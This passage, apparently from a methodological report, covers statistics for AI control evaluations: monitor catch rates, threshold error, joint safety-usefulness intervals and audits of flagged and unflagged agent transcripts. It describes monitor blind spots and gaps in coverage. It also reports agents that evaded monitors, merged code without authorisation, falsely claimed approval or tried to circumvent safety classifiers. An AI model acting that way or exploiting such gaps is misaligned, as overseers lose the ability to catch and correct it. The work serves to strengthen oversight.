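| Office task completed | up to 20 tasks, 30 runs | 0.58 |
| Sensitive office task completed safely | up to 24 tasks, 30 runs | 0.47 |
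| Unsafe action on a sensitive office task | up to 24 tasks, 30 runs | 0.35 |

Li and colleagues cite the reliabilities for ten runs to support using five runs per task in the main experiment. With five runs, the same formula gives lower values, about 0.88 for task success and 0.73 for unsafe actions. The average scores on six of the 40 tasks differed by more than 0.3 between the pilot and the main experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1 for ordinary tasks and from −1 to 1 for sensitive ones. A catch rate for a single task is also imprecise with so few runs. If the monitor's true catch rate on a task is 50%, an estimate from five attacks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Five attacks per task can be enough to estimate the overall catch rate but too few to identify the tasks on which the monitor is weak.

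### Rerunning the scorer

To isolate the scorer's part of the variation, experimenters have to keep the trajectories fixed and score them again.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated both the agent runs and the scoring. Their benchmark tests agents that receive images from a simulated user and act on them with software tools. A language model judges each trajectory on five criteria, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all five. For two agents, they repeated the full benchmark three times. Separately, they had the judge score a fixed set of trajectories three times.

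| Agent | Standard deviation over three agent reruns (points) | Standard deviation over three judge reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The first column combines variation from the agent, the judge and the simulated user, because every agent rerun also received a fresh judgement and restarted the simulated user, which is a language model too. Subtracting the judge's variance, taken from the second column, leaves the variation from the agent and the simulated user. For GPT-5.4 this is 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of 0.75 points. For Kimi 2.6 the result is negative, which is impossible for a true variance but can easily happen with estimates this noisy.

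The two tests may not have used identical configurations either. Ma and colleagues label the GPT-5.4 agent "thinking-high" in the first test and "code-exec" in the second. Both labels may describe the same setup, since the main experiment used code execution throughout. The success rates in the judge test also correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 265 scenarios, but the published benchmark has 258.

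Even with identical configurations, three runs would be too few for a comparison. For the GPT-5.4 reruns, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.6 to 7.6 points. With 258 scenarios and a 41.5% success rate, the standard deviation could not exceed 3.1 points if outcomes were independent, so the interval rules out very little. Averaged over the two agents, the judge's variance is 78% of the variance between agent reruns. That would make the judge the larger source of noise, but the ratio could be wrong by a factor of almost ten in either direction.

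Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small compared with the differences between strong and weak agents. Their data make that plausible for the largest differences, such as the gap between the best agent (48.8%) and the worst (11.6%). They do not show whether the agent or the judge contributes more noise.

A judge can also be consistently wrong. Scores from three readings by the same judge differed by less than two points, but replacing it with a different model raised the best agent's score from 48.8% to as much as 58.5%. On a sample of 100 trajectories, the original judge passed 34, while the majority of three human experts passed 44.

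A monitor's score can vary because of how the evaluators set it up. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the monitor writes out its reasoning and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If it refuses to answer or gives no valid score, the experimenters record a 5. With a threshold of 7, a trajectory that scores 9 on one reading would go unflagged on another if the monitor refused. Evaluators who repeat the scoring should therefore count invalid answers separately. A better prompt or an automatic retry might remove the variation those answers cause.

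### What carries over to catch rates

None of these ICCs describes a monitor. The closest is probably the one for unsafe actions, which concerns harm during otherwise ordinary work (the earlier estimates for other agents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9). But in the main experiment, the agent used in the pilot took an unsafe action in about half of its runs on sensitive tasks, while a good monitor misses far fewer than half of attacks.

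A monitor's catches could be more consistent than an agent's successes. An agent might reach the same harmful change by many routes, and if the change itself reveals the attack, the monitor will catch it each time. Catches could also be less consistent than successes if many attacks score close to the threshold. Moving the threshold can then change the ICC, even though the trajectories and scores stay the same. Evaluators who keep the raw scores can calculate the ICC for every threshold they are considering.

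Unlike ordinary benchmark runs, attack runs also vary in whether they qualify for the evaluation. Storf and colleagues kept only trajectories in which a check confirmed that the harmful side task had succeeded, which excluded about 49% of the runs with a side task. If they repeated the experiment, a different set of runs would pass the check, and the number per task would change. Tasks on which attacks rarely succeed would contribute few trajectories or none. An evaluation that filters this way needs more attack runs than the number of trajectories it aims to keep.

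The standard error of the overall catch rate depends only moderately on the ICC. In the 40-task example, the standard error for the task population is 3.1 points at an ICC of 0.30 and 4.3 points at 0.77, so an evaluator with no data on the ICC could plan for 4.3 points.

### A crossed design

None of these studies reran both the agent and the monitor in a crossed design and reported the variance of the catch rate. A cluster bootstrap over tasks captures both agent sampling and monitor sampling, so this gap does not invalidate the intervals in ordinary control evaluations. But it leaves evaluators without the information they need to choose between more agent runs and more monitor readings.

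In a crossed design, every monitor run scores the trajectories from every agent run. Suppose evaluators run the agent five times on each of 40 tasks and have the monitor score all 200 trajectories three times. The 600 verdicts form a grid, with a row for each agent run and a column for each monitor run. Ma and colleagues filled in only parts of such a grid. When they reran the agent, each run received one new judgement, and when they reran the judge, it scored only a single agent run.

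The analyst can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation by counting how often pairs of verdicts disagree. The expected disagreement rates below are for the earlier example, in which the catch rate is 90%, the ICC is 0.48 and a quarter of the within-task variance comes from the monitor.

| Pair of verdicts | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same trajectory, two readings | 2.3% |
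| Same task, two different trajectories | 9.4% |
| Two different tasks | 18.0% |

Two readings of the same trajectory can disagree only because of the monitor, and they do so 2.3% of the time. If the monitor flags a trajectory with probability q, two readings disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of one reading. The monitor sampling variance is therefore half of 2.3%, or 0.012. Readings of two trajectories on the same task disagree 9.4% of the time, because of the agent or the monitor, so half the difference between 9.4% and 2.3% is the agent sampling variance, 0.035. Readings of trajectories on different tasks disagree 18.0% of the time, and half the difference between 18.0% and 9.4% is the between-task variance, 0.043. A cluster bootstrap over tasks gives intervals for these estimates.

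The monitor's part of the variation would be the hardest to estimate. With these numbers, the three readings would disagree on only about seven of the 200 trajectories. That count would vary by two or three by chance, giving the estimate a relative error of nearly 40%. Rescoring is usually much cheaper than running the agent again, so the evaluators could take ten readings of each trajectory instead of three.

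Evaluators should also spread the monitor runs over several days. If the provider updates the model or changes its servers, all the scores in one monitor run may shift together, and runs done in a single session would not show this. In the example, if the monitor's readings of the same 200 trajectories were independent, the catch rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points between monitor runs. A much larger spread would point to a shared shift, but three monitor runs would rarely be enough to detect one.

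The evaluators should also rescore the honest trajectories in each monitor run. They can calculate the catch rate once with the original threshold and once with a threshold reset to give the chosen false alarm rate. If the scores of honest and attack trajectories all rise by the same amount, resetting the threshold will cancel the shift. A deployed monitor with a fixed threshold would not be corrected this way, so its catch rate and false alarm rate would both change.

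## Estimating safety and usefulness from the same evaluation

Because evaluators set the monitor's threshold using honest trajectories and count catches among attack trajectories, the measured catch rate contains sampling error from both groups. The threshold also determines how much honest work the monitor interrupts, so an error in it moves safety and usefulness in opposite directions.

### How far off the threshold can be

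Suppose reviewers can read 1% of honest trajectories, and the evaluators have 500 honest trajectories for setting the threshold. The evaluators set it at the fifth-highest honest score, and the monitor flags any trajectory that scores above it.

The true false alarm rate at this threshold is probably not exactly 1%, and the size of the error doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If the threshold is the Kth highest of N independent scores with no ties, the true false alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof of this classical result. For each honest score, some share of all possible honest trajectories would score higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true false alarm rate is the Kth smallest of them, which is why it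 follows the beta distribution.

With K = 5 and N = 500, the average false alarm rate is 5/501, or almost exactly 1%. But the true rate is between 0.3% and 2.0% for 95% of such samples, and above 1% for 44% of them. The relative error depends mainly on K, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it if the target is proportionally stricter. Cooper and colleagues' example has 5,000 scores and a target of 0.1%, which again puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score, and the range is 0.032% to 0.205%. With 2,500 honest trajectories and a 1% budget, the threshold would be the 25th-highest score, and the range would narrow to about 0.65% to 1.4%.

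These ranges are too narrow if the honest trajectories come from a small set of tasks. For example, if the five highest scores all come from one unusual task, a different sample of tasks could change the threshold a lot.

Ties cause a different problem for monitors that score in whole numbers. If two of the 500 honest trajectories score above 7 and another 12 score exactly 7, the evaluators can have a false alarm rate of 0.4% or 2.8% in their sample, but nothing in between.

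A developer who has promised reviewers a false alarm rate of at most 1% needs a stricter threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tests monitors that read an agent's internal activations, and uses the beta distribution to choose thresholds that keep the false alarm rate within a budget with 95% confidence. For 500 honest trajectories and a 1% budget, this rule selects the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest, and the average false alarm rate falls to 0.4%. The rule requires at least 59 independent honest trajectories for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. One of Gao's four data sets had only 23 independent honest cases, too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao sets no threshold for it.

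The guarantee fails if later honest work differs from the sample. In another data set, thresholds intended for a false alarm rate of 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Adding honest trajectories like the original ones would not correct such a mismatch.

### The effect on the catch rate

How far a threshold error moves the catch rate depends on how many attacks score close to the threshold. The next table shows two invented monitors that both catch 90% of attacks when the false alarm rate is exactly 1%. The first monitor's attack scores are bunched just above the threshold, and the second's are spread widely. (In both cases the scores follow normal distributions. The attack scores have the same standard deviation as the honest scores for the first monitor, and four times that for the second.)

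| True false alarm rate | Catch rate, bunched scores | Catch rate, spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 81% | 88% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 2% | 94% | 91% |

The evaluators believe that they are measuring the middle row, but their threshold could easily have put them in the top or bottom one.

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* derives a formula for this error for drug screening, where chemists ask what share of active molecules rank above a given share of inactive ones. For catch rates, it becomes

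variance = c(1 − c)/n_attack + s² × f(1 − f)/n_honest,

where c is the catch rate, f is the false alarm rate and s is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate. The first monitor has a slope of 6.6 at this point, so an extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms raises its catch rate by about 0.66 points. With 500 honest trajectories, the second term alone gives a standard error of 2.9 points. For the other monitor the slope is 1.6, and the standard error is 0.7 points.

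In the example with 40 tasks and five attacks on each, the standard error for the task population was 3.6 points if the threshold is treated as fixed. Including the threshold error for the first monitor raises it to 4.7 points. For the catch rate on these 40 tasks only, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the sampling of honest trajectories becomes the main source of error. Increasing the number of honest trajectories from 500 to 2,000 would halve the threshold error and reduce the two standard errors to 3.9 and 2.1 points. Honest trajectories may also be easier to produce than attacks, since nobody has to design a side task for them.

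The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not reveal this problem, because it averages over all thresholds. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out.

### Refitting the threshold in the bootstrap

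A bootstrap that keeps the original threshold in every replicate leaves out the threshold error. To include it in a cluster bootstrap over tasks, the analyst draws tasks with all their honest and attack trajectories in each replicate, sets a new threshold on the resampled honest trajectories using the original rule and budget, and computes the catch rate at that threshold.

If the honest trajectories come from separate tasks, the analyst resamples those tasks separately. With 500 independent honest trajectories and a 1% budget, the refitted threshold will usually lie between the second-highest and the eleventh-highest of the original scores. It can never exceed the highest, because the bootstrap cannot produce honest trajectories more suspicious than any in the sample.

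Refitted thresholds can vary much more than overall measures of accuracy such as AUROC. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, which validates a laboratory test for a disease of cats, refitted the test's cut-off in 3,000 resamples. The middle 95% of the cut-offs ran from 3.62 to 17.42, with a median of 6.30, while the AUROC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990. These cut-offs maximised overall accuracy instead of meeting a false alarm budget, but both kinds of threshold depend on the few cases near the boundary.

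Evaluators need to refit the threshold if they claim that a monitor catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. If they claim instead that it catches 90% of attacks at a threshold of 0.12, they don't need to refit, because the deployed monitor will use the same 0.12. The false alarm rate at that threshold is then uncertain, so they have to report an interval for it as well.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) use *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, to give both kinds of interval for a clinical score that predicts poor recovery after a brain haemorrhage. At a fixed cut-off, the interval was 26% to 54% for the catch rate and 1.1% to 11% for the false alarm rate. With the false alarm rate fixed at 10%, the catch rate's interval was higher and wider, at 33% to 69%. Robin and colleagues warn against reporting only the catch rate's interval for a fixed cut-off.

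### False alarms per action and per trajectory

A monitor that scores every action has many chances to raise a false alarm in one trajectory. If each of n honest actions has a probability p of being flagged, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% per action and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a trajectory of 50 actions is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. To keep the rate per trajectory at 1%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.02%.

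Alarms within a trajectory are rarely independent. Gao notes that, without assuming independence, we know only that the trajectory rate lies between p and np, here 1% and 50%. For example, suppose one honest trajectory in ten involves unusual work on which the monitor flags 10% of actions, and the monitor never flags anything in the others. The rate per action is still 1%, but only 9.9% of trajectories contain a false alarm. Reviewers therefore can't work out how many trajectories they will have to read from the rate per action alone.

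The evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by setting the threshold from the highest action score in each honest trajectory. With 500 trajectories and a 1% budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest of these scores, and the beta distribution above applies. This budget holds only for trajectories of similar length. If alarms are independent and the threshold gives a 1% rate on trajectories of 20 actions, trajectories of 200 actions have a rate of 9.6%.

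The catch rate has to use the same unit as the false alarm rate. If a flag on any action counts as a catch, a monitor that flags 1% of actions at random will catch 39.5% of 50-action attacks. It will also flag 39.5% of honest 50-action trajectories, so it can't distinguish attacks from honest work. Comparing its catch rate per trajectory with its 1% false alarm rate per action would make it look useful.

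### Safety and usefulness as a pair

Developers often want to know whether one set of safeguards offers a better combination of safety and usefulness than another. The invented counts at the start gave a safety of 85% and a usefulness of 76%. If each has a standard error of 4 points, the separate 95% intervals are about 77% to 93% and 68% to 84%. On a graph with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other, the two intervals form a rectangle, but not every point inside it is necessarily plausible.

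Separate intervals for the catch rate and the false alarm rate can be combined in one simple case, with a small adjustment. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes that when the threshold is fixed in advance and the observations are independent, the two estimates are also independent, because they come from different observations. Two independent 95% intervals both contain their true values about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so an analyst who wants 95% coverage for the pair can use intervals of about 97.5% each.

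Estimates of safety and usefulness from the same control evaluation are usually correlated. If the sample gives the monitor a low threshold, the monitor catches more attacks but also halts more honest work. On tasks that suit it, the agent may both complete more honest work and succeed at more side tasks, so a sample with many such tasks will show high usefulness and low safety.

Suppose that safety and usefulness have a correlation of −0.7 across tasks, and that both have an ICC of 0.48, as before. With five honest and five attack trajectories per task, the correlation between the two estimates is about −0.6, even if the threshold is fixed. This correlation is weaker than −0.7 because the agent's sampling noise is independent between honest and attack runs. With one trajectory of each kind per task, the correlation would be about −0.3.

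The joint bootstrap preserves this correlation. The analyst draws tasks with all their honest and attack trajectories, refits the threshold, and records safety and usefulness together as one point. A few thousand repetitions produce a cloud of points, and the joint region is an area that contains 95% of them. For a roughly normal cloud, the region is an ellipse. Let x and y be the distances of a candidate pair from the two estimates, each divided by its standard error, and let r be the correlation in the cloud. The ellipse consists of the pairs for which

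(x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²) ≤ 5.99.

With standard errors of 4 points and a correlation of −0.6, this region differs noticeably from the rectangle.

| Safety | Usefulness | In the rectangle? | In the joint region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 70% | Yes | No |
| 79% | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| 76.6% | 84.4% | No | Yes |

A safety of 79% and a usefulness of 70% are each plausible alone, but the data make it very unlikely that both are that low. The correlation between the two estimates also changes the error of any score that combines them. Here, the average of safety and usefulness has a standard error of 1.8 points, whereas it would be 2.8 points if the estimates were independent. The difference between safety and usefulness has a larger error than it would if they were independent.

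When safety is close to 100%, the cloud of points is lopsided and the ellipse can extend past 100%. Plotting the points themselves, or a contour around the densest 95% of them, is then better.

It is simpler to support a claim that safety and usefulness each meet a minimum. If the developer requires at least 75% safety and at least 65% usefulness, the evaluators can compute a one-sided 95% lower bound for each and make the claim only if both bounds are at or above their minimums. The chance of wrongly making the claim is then at most 5%, however the two estimates are correlated.

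### Comparing two monitors on the same trajectories

When two monitors score the same attack trajectories, only the trajectories on which they disagree affect the difference in their catch rates. Suppose evaluators run one attack on each of 200 tasks, and both monitors score all 200 attacks.

| | Second monitor flags | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor flags | 165 | 15 |
| First monitor misses | 5 | 15 |

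The first monitor catches 90% of the attacks and the second catches 85%. If the two results came from separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points and the 95% interval would run from −1.5 to 11.5 points. The paired standard error is

√[(15 + 5) − (15 − 5)²/200]/200,

or 2.2 points, which gives an interval from 0.7 to 9.3 points. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* applies the same idea to software updates. It takes the old model's known sensitivity and specificity and adjusts them using the cases on which the old and new models disagree.

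The next table shows how much sharing trajectories adds to sharing tasks, again using 40 tasks with five attacks each. The calculation assumes that both monitors have the same variances as before, with three quarters of the within-task variance due to the agent, and that their flag probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, both across tasks and across trajectories of the same task. The thresholds are fixed.

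| Design | Standard error of the difference, task population | Standard error of the difference, these 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 5.1 | – |
| Same tasks, separate trajectories | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Same tasks and trajectories | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The last design also needs the fewest agent runs, 200 instead of 400. To match its precision on these 40 tasks with separate trajectories, the evaluators would need 500 runs for each monitor, or 1,000 in total.

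Pairing does not reduce the monitors' own sampling variance, because each monitor still scores each trajectory separately. Repeated scoring therefore helps more when comparing monitors than when measuring one. On these 40 tasks, scoring each trajectory three times would reduce the error in the comparison from 1.4 points to 1.0, whereas it reduced the error for a single monitor only from 1.5 to 1.4.

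Evaluators comparing agents can usually reuse only the tasks, since each agent has to produce its own trajectories. For HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a typical standard error of 6 points for an unpaired difference between two models and 4 points for a paired one. Reducing this to 1 or 2 points requires both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used a paired bootstrap over 40 scenarios, which was precise enough to separate a model that broke rules in 62.8% of runs from two that did so in 43.8%.

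When two monitors are compared at the same false alarm rate, each replicate has to refit both thresholds on the same resampled honest trajectories. A test of this kind by Robin and colleagues rebuilds both ROC curves in each of 2,000 resamples, takes the difference in catch rates at the chosen false alarm rate, and uses the standard deviation of those differences as the standard error. The threshold errors partly cancel if the same honest trajectories get high suspicion scores from both monitors. Otherwise, the threshold error can be larger than the error that pairing removes.

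Pairing on stored trajectories stops working when a monitor changes what the agent does next. Stored trajectories are enough if the monitor only reads finished trajectories or ends a run at its first flag, because the analyst can cut each one off where the monitor would have stopped it. But if a flag blocks one action and lets the agent continue, the stored trajectory does not show what the agent would have done next. Gao makes the same point about repeated attempts at a task, noting that scoring ten stored attempts does not simulate a monitor that halts at its first alarm and prevents later attempts.

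The evaluators then have to run the agent separately under each monitor. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, similarly run their agents afresh for each software library, because the agents write different programs depending on which library they receive. They combine the two rerun standard errors as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This is correct for a fixed set of tasks, since the reruns are independent, and gives 2.2 points in the example. For a claim about the task population, the formula would give 5.1 points and would not account for the shared tasks. Subtracting the catch rates task by task and resampling the tasks would give 3.0 points.

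If the evaluators can save and restore the agent's environment, they can recover part of the lost precision. They run the agent once until either monitor raises its first flag, then continue from that point in two branches, one under each monitor. The two branches share everything before the flag, including any early decisions that make the attack unusually easy or hard to catch.

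## Evidence from audited transcripts and deployed monitors

In a control evaluation, the evaluators know which trajectories are attacks because they instructed the agent to carry them out. Nobody knows this about an agent's ordinary work. A developer who runs a monitor on real activity can count the incidents the monitor finds, but the catch rate also depends on the incidents it misses.

Suppose a monitor finds 160 real incidents in a month. Its catch rate was 94% if it missed ten others, but only 9% if it missed 1,600. A change in the count is also ambiguous, since a rise from 160 to 200 could mean that the monitor improved or that the agent misbehaved more often.

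### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both described their internal monitoring in 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, covers a monitor that reads employees' sessions with the company's coding agent. A classifier filters common kinds of false positive out of the monitor's flags, another model summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives incident rates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, describes a multi-stage monitor whose detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute.

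| Document | Flags or incidents | Denominator | Audit of unflagged activity | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | About 10,000 flags a week | Share of activity covered, no total | Human audits of a small subset, no miss rate | None |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Under 0.01% of monitored completions | Monitored completions, number not stated | None described | None |
| OpenAI, August post | None | None | None described | None |

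None of these figures gives a catch rate on real activity. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic did measure the monitor's catch rate on constructed attacks. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic trajectories (exact 95% interval 86% to 95%), all 37 in a set from UK AISI (91% to 100%), 98% of 46 from another group (88% to 100%), and all five real trajectories that staff had edited by hand (48% to 100%). These intervals assume that the trajectories within each set are independent.

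Those tests left out the classifier that removes false positives. If it wrongly discards one flagged attack in ten, the 91% falls to 82%. The monitor also doesn't check every action. For more than 90% of employees, it runs on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands, and each check also covers the earlier actions in the session. If the checks fall at random on one action in ten, an attack followed by 19 more actions has an 88% chance of being covered by at least one check, while an attack in the last action has a 10% chance.

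Anthropic found attempts by Opus 5 to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and one trajectory can contain many. With 100 per trajectory, a rate just under 0.01% could mean an incident in almost 1% of trajectories. Anthropic also concludes that Opus 5 circumvents restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, another of its models, but that comparison holds only if the monitor catches the same share of incidents from both.

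Anthropic separately reviewed about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training using model-written summaries, and had Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full. A behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 10,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing in 400 random transcripts, so 400 full readings are too few to measure how often the summaries miss behaviour that rare.

According to OpenAI's post, before the summer the company focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not apply it to every run in which a model used tools. An audit of monitored runs would miss any incidents in the others. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, but that target does not measure how much concerning activity the monitoring misses.

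### Auditing flagged and unflagged transcripts

To estimate a monitor's misses, reviewers have to read some transcripts it did not flag. In a stratified audit, they draw one random sample from the flagged transcripts and another from the unflagged ones, label both, and scale each result up to the size of its group.

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 200. Reviewers check 50 of the flagged ones and find that 40 are real incidents, so they estimate that 80% of the flags, or 160, are real. They also check 100 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find one incident, so they estimate that 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 98, are incidents the monitor missed. The estimated catch rate is 160/(160 + 98), or 62%.

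This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single miss. The exact 95% interval for one incident in 100 transcripts runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, or about 2 to 534 missed incidents. With 160 real flags, the catch rate could be from roughly 23% to 98%.

The next table shows how much the result depends on luck. The last column gives the probability of each outcome if exactly 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain an incident.

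| Misses found in 100 unflagged transcripts | Estimated catch rate | Range from uncertainty about misses | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% to 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 62% | 23% to 98% | 37% |
| 2 | 45% | 19% to 87% | 18% |

The flagged sample contributes little to the error. The interval for the share of flags that are real is 66% to 90%, and that uncertainty alone would move the catch rate only between 57% and 65%. Reviewers can therefore estimate the catch rate more precisely by spending most of their time on unflagged transcripts. In this example, the usual approximation for the variance of a ratio puts the best split at about 20 unflagged transcripts for each flagged one. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and found ten incidents, the range for the catch rate would narrow to between 47% and 77%.

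Reviewers can also use the monitor's scores to choose which transcripts to read. Suppose 800 of the unflagged transcripts have scores just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 98 misses, while the other 9,000 contain 18. Reading 50 from each group gives a standard error of 66 for the number of misses, compared with 98 for a simple random sample of 100. A simple random sample would need about 217 transcripts to reach a standard error of 66.

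Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the cases into groups and, within each group, sample more of the cases that the model's scores suggest are likely errors. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On an image classifier with a 1% error rate, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate about ninefold compared with random sampling of 100 cases. The gains depend on the scores. On a breast cancer data set, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it better than random. On a set of handwritten digits, adding the groups made score-based sampling less efficient.

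A monitor's worst misses may be attacks that it scores as completely harmless. An audit that concentrates on transcripts near the threshold will rarely sample these attacks, and each one it does find will carry a large weight in the estimate. In the two-group example, about three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 9,000 low-scoring transcripts.

### Scanners checked against human labels

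In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) carried out a stratified audit of agent transcripts. They looked for benchmark flaws rather than attacks, but the statistical problem is the same. Their scanners are language models that read a transcript and score it from 0 to 3 for one type of flaw, and a score of 2 or more counts as a flag. The four types of flaw are answers the agent can access, unclear requirements for the answer format, answers that are easy to guess, and broken tools.

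Mohl and colleagues developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, then froze the scanners and tested them on another set. For each test benchmark, they aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, where that many existed. They used inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

They wanted about 100 verified positives (transcripts in which reviewers confirmed the flaw), which they calculated would give a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points for a scanner that catches 85%. If 10% of transcripts contained the flaw, a random sample would need about 1,000 transcripts to supply that many. Even the enriched sample yielded fewer than 100 verified positives for each of the four flaws.

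| Flaw | Verified positives | Catch rate, GPT-5.4 scanner | Catch rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner | Catch rate, flag by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accessible | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) | 75% (63–88%) |
| Format unclear | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) | 61% (40–89%) |
| Easy to guess | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) | 93% (79–100%) |
| Broken tools | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) | 78% (45–100%) |

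The weights change some of these results a lot. The GPT-5.4 scanner flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts with an unclear answer format, an unweighted catch rate of 70%. The weighted rate is 25%, so the missed transcripts must have had, on average, about seven times the weight of the caught ones. The six missed transcripts therefore account for three quarters of the estimated total.

Some of the intervals are probably too narrow. For answers that are easy to guess, the GPT-5.4 scanner missed one of 19 positives. The published interval starts at 80%, but an exact interval for 18 out of 19 starts at 74%, even before allowing for unequal weights.

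Reviewers still need to read unflagged transcripts when two monitors are used. If the monitors missed incidents independently, the first monitor's catch rate would equal the share of the second monitor's catches that the first also caught. For accessible answers, the published counts imply that GPT-5.4 flagged 31 of the 32 positives that Sonnet flagged, which suggests a catch rate of 97%. But reviewers found nine more positives that both monitors had missed, and the weighted catch rate was only 70%. Incidents that are easy for one monitor to catch tend to be easy for the other, so the overlap overstates both catch rates.

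### How many transcripts to read

Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many transcripts someone must read to show that a flaw is uncommon. If a share p of transcripts contain the flaw and the reader detects a share s of those, the probability of finding none in n transcripts is

(1 − p × s)^n.

As in the exact bound for a monitor with no misses, n must be large enough to make this probability at most 5%. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, a perfect reader needs 59 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assume that a human detects 80% of the flaws, which gives about 75, and that a scanner detects 50%, which gives about 120. (For a limit of 2.5%, they give 99 transcripts for a perfect reader and 199 for a scanner. Those numbers match a limit of 3%, and the formula gives 119 and 239 for 2.5%.)

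They call the assumed 50% detection rate conservative, but five of the eight scanner results in the table above are lower. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% would require scanning 239 transcripts at a detection rate of 25%, and about 350 at 17%. The calculation also assumes that someone checks every apparent flaw, so that the final count contains no false positives.

The same formula shows why audits provide so little evidence about rare attacks. To rule out an attack rate of 0.1% or more, a person who detects 80% of attacks would have to read about 3,700 transcripts and find no attacks.

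### When the reviewers are wrong

In the worked example, the audit treated the reviewers' labels as correct. Suppose that reviewers recognise only 80% of the incidents in unflagged transcripts, but all of those in flagged ones, where they can use the monitor's explanation to see what to look for. The 98 estimated misses would then represent about 122 real ones, and the catch rate would be 57% instead of 62%. If the reviewers miss the same subtle incidents as the monitor, auditing more transcripts won't reveal them.

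Reviewers can also mistake harmless transcripts for incidents. If they do this 1% of the time, they will find about one "miss" in every 100 unflagged transcripts even if the monitor caught every incident. In the example, that would reduce the apparent catch rate from 100% to 62%. A second reviewer should therefore check every miss, particularly since each one counts for 98 transcripts.

Mohl and colleagues resolved ambiguous cases in group discussions, and they report that graders often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw. During the test, reviewers could see the scanners' output. This may have helped them find real flaws in long transcripts, but it may also have biased their labels towards the scanners' output, which would raise the measured catch rates. On the development set, where reviewers did not use the scanners, GPT-5.4 caught 53% of accessible answers, compared with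 70% in the test. The two sets contain different benchmarks, so this gap can't be attributed solely to reviewers seeing the scanners' output.

The scanners' disagreements came more from the choice of model than from random variation between repeated runs. In the development set, repeated runs of the GPT-5.4 scanner for accessible answers had a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each model's agreement with people was between 0.4 and 0.5, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet agreed with each other only about as well. Some of the disagreement in the test set came from a customer service benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to the agent. GPT-5.4 often treated ordinary information in these conversations as a leaked answer, while Sonnet did not.

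### What real activity adds and what it lacks

Real transcripts show what agents do when nobody has told them to misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of monitor evasion and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of them. For example, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. If the sessions are independent, the sampling error on a 2% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but errors in detecting the cases could be much larger.

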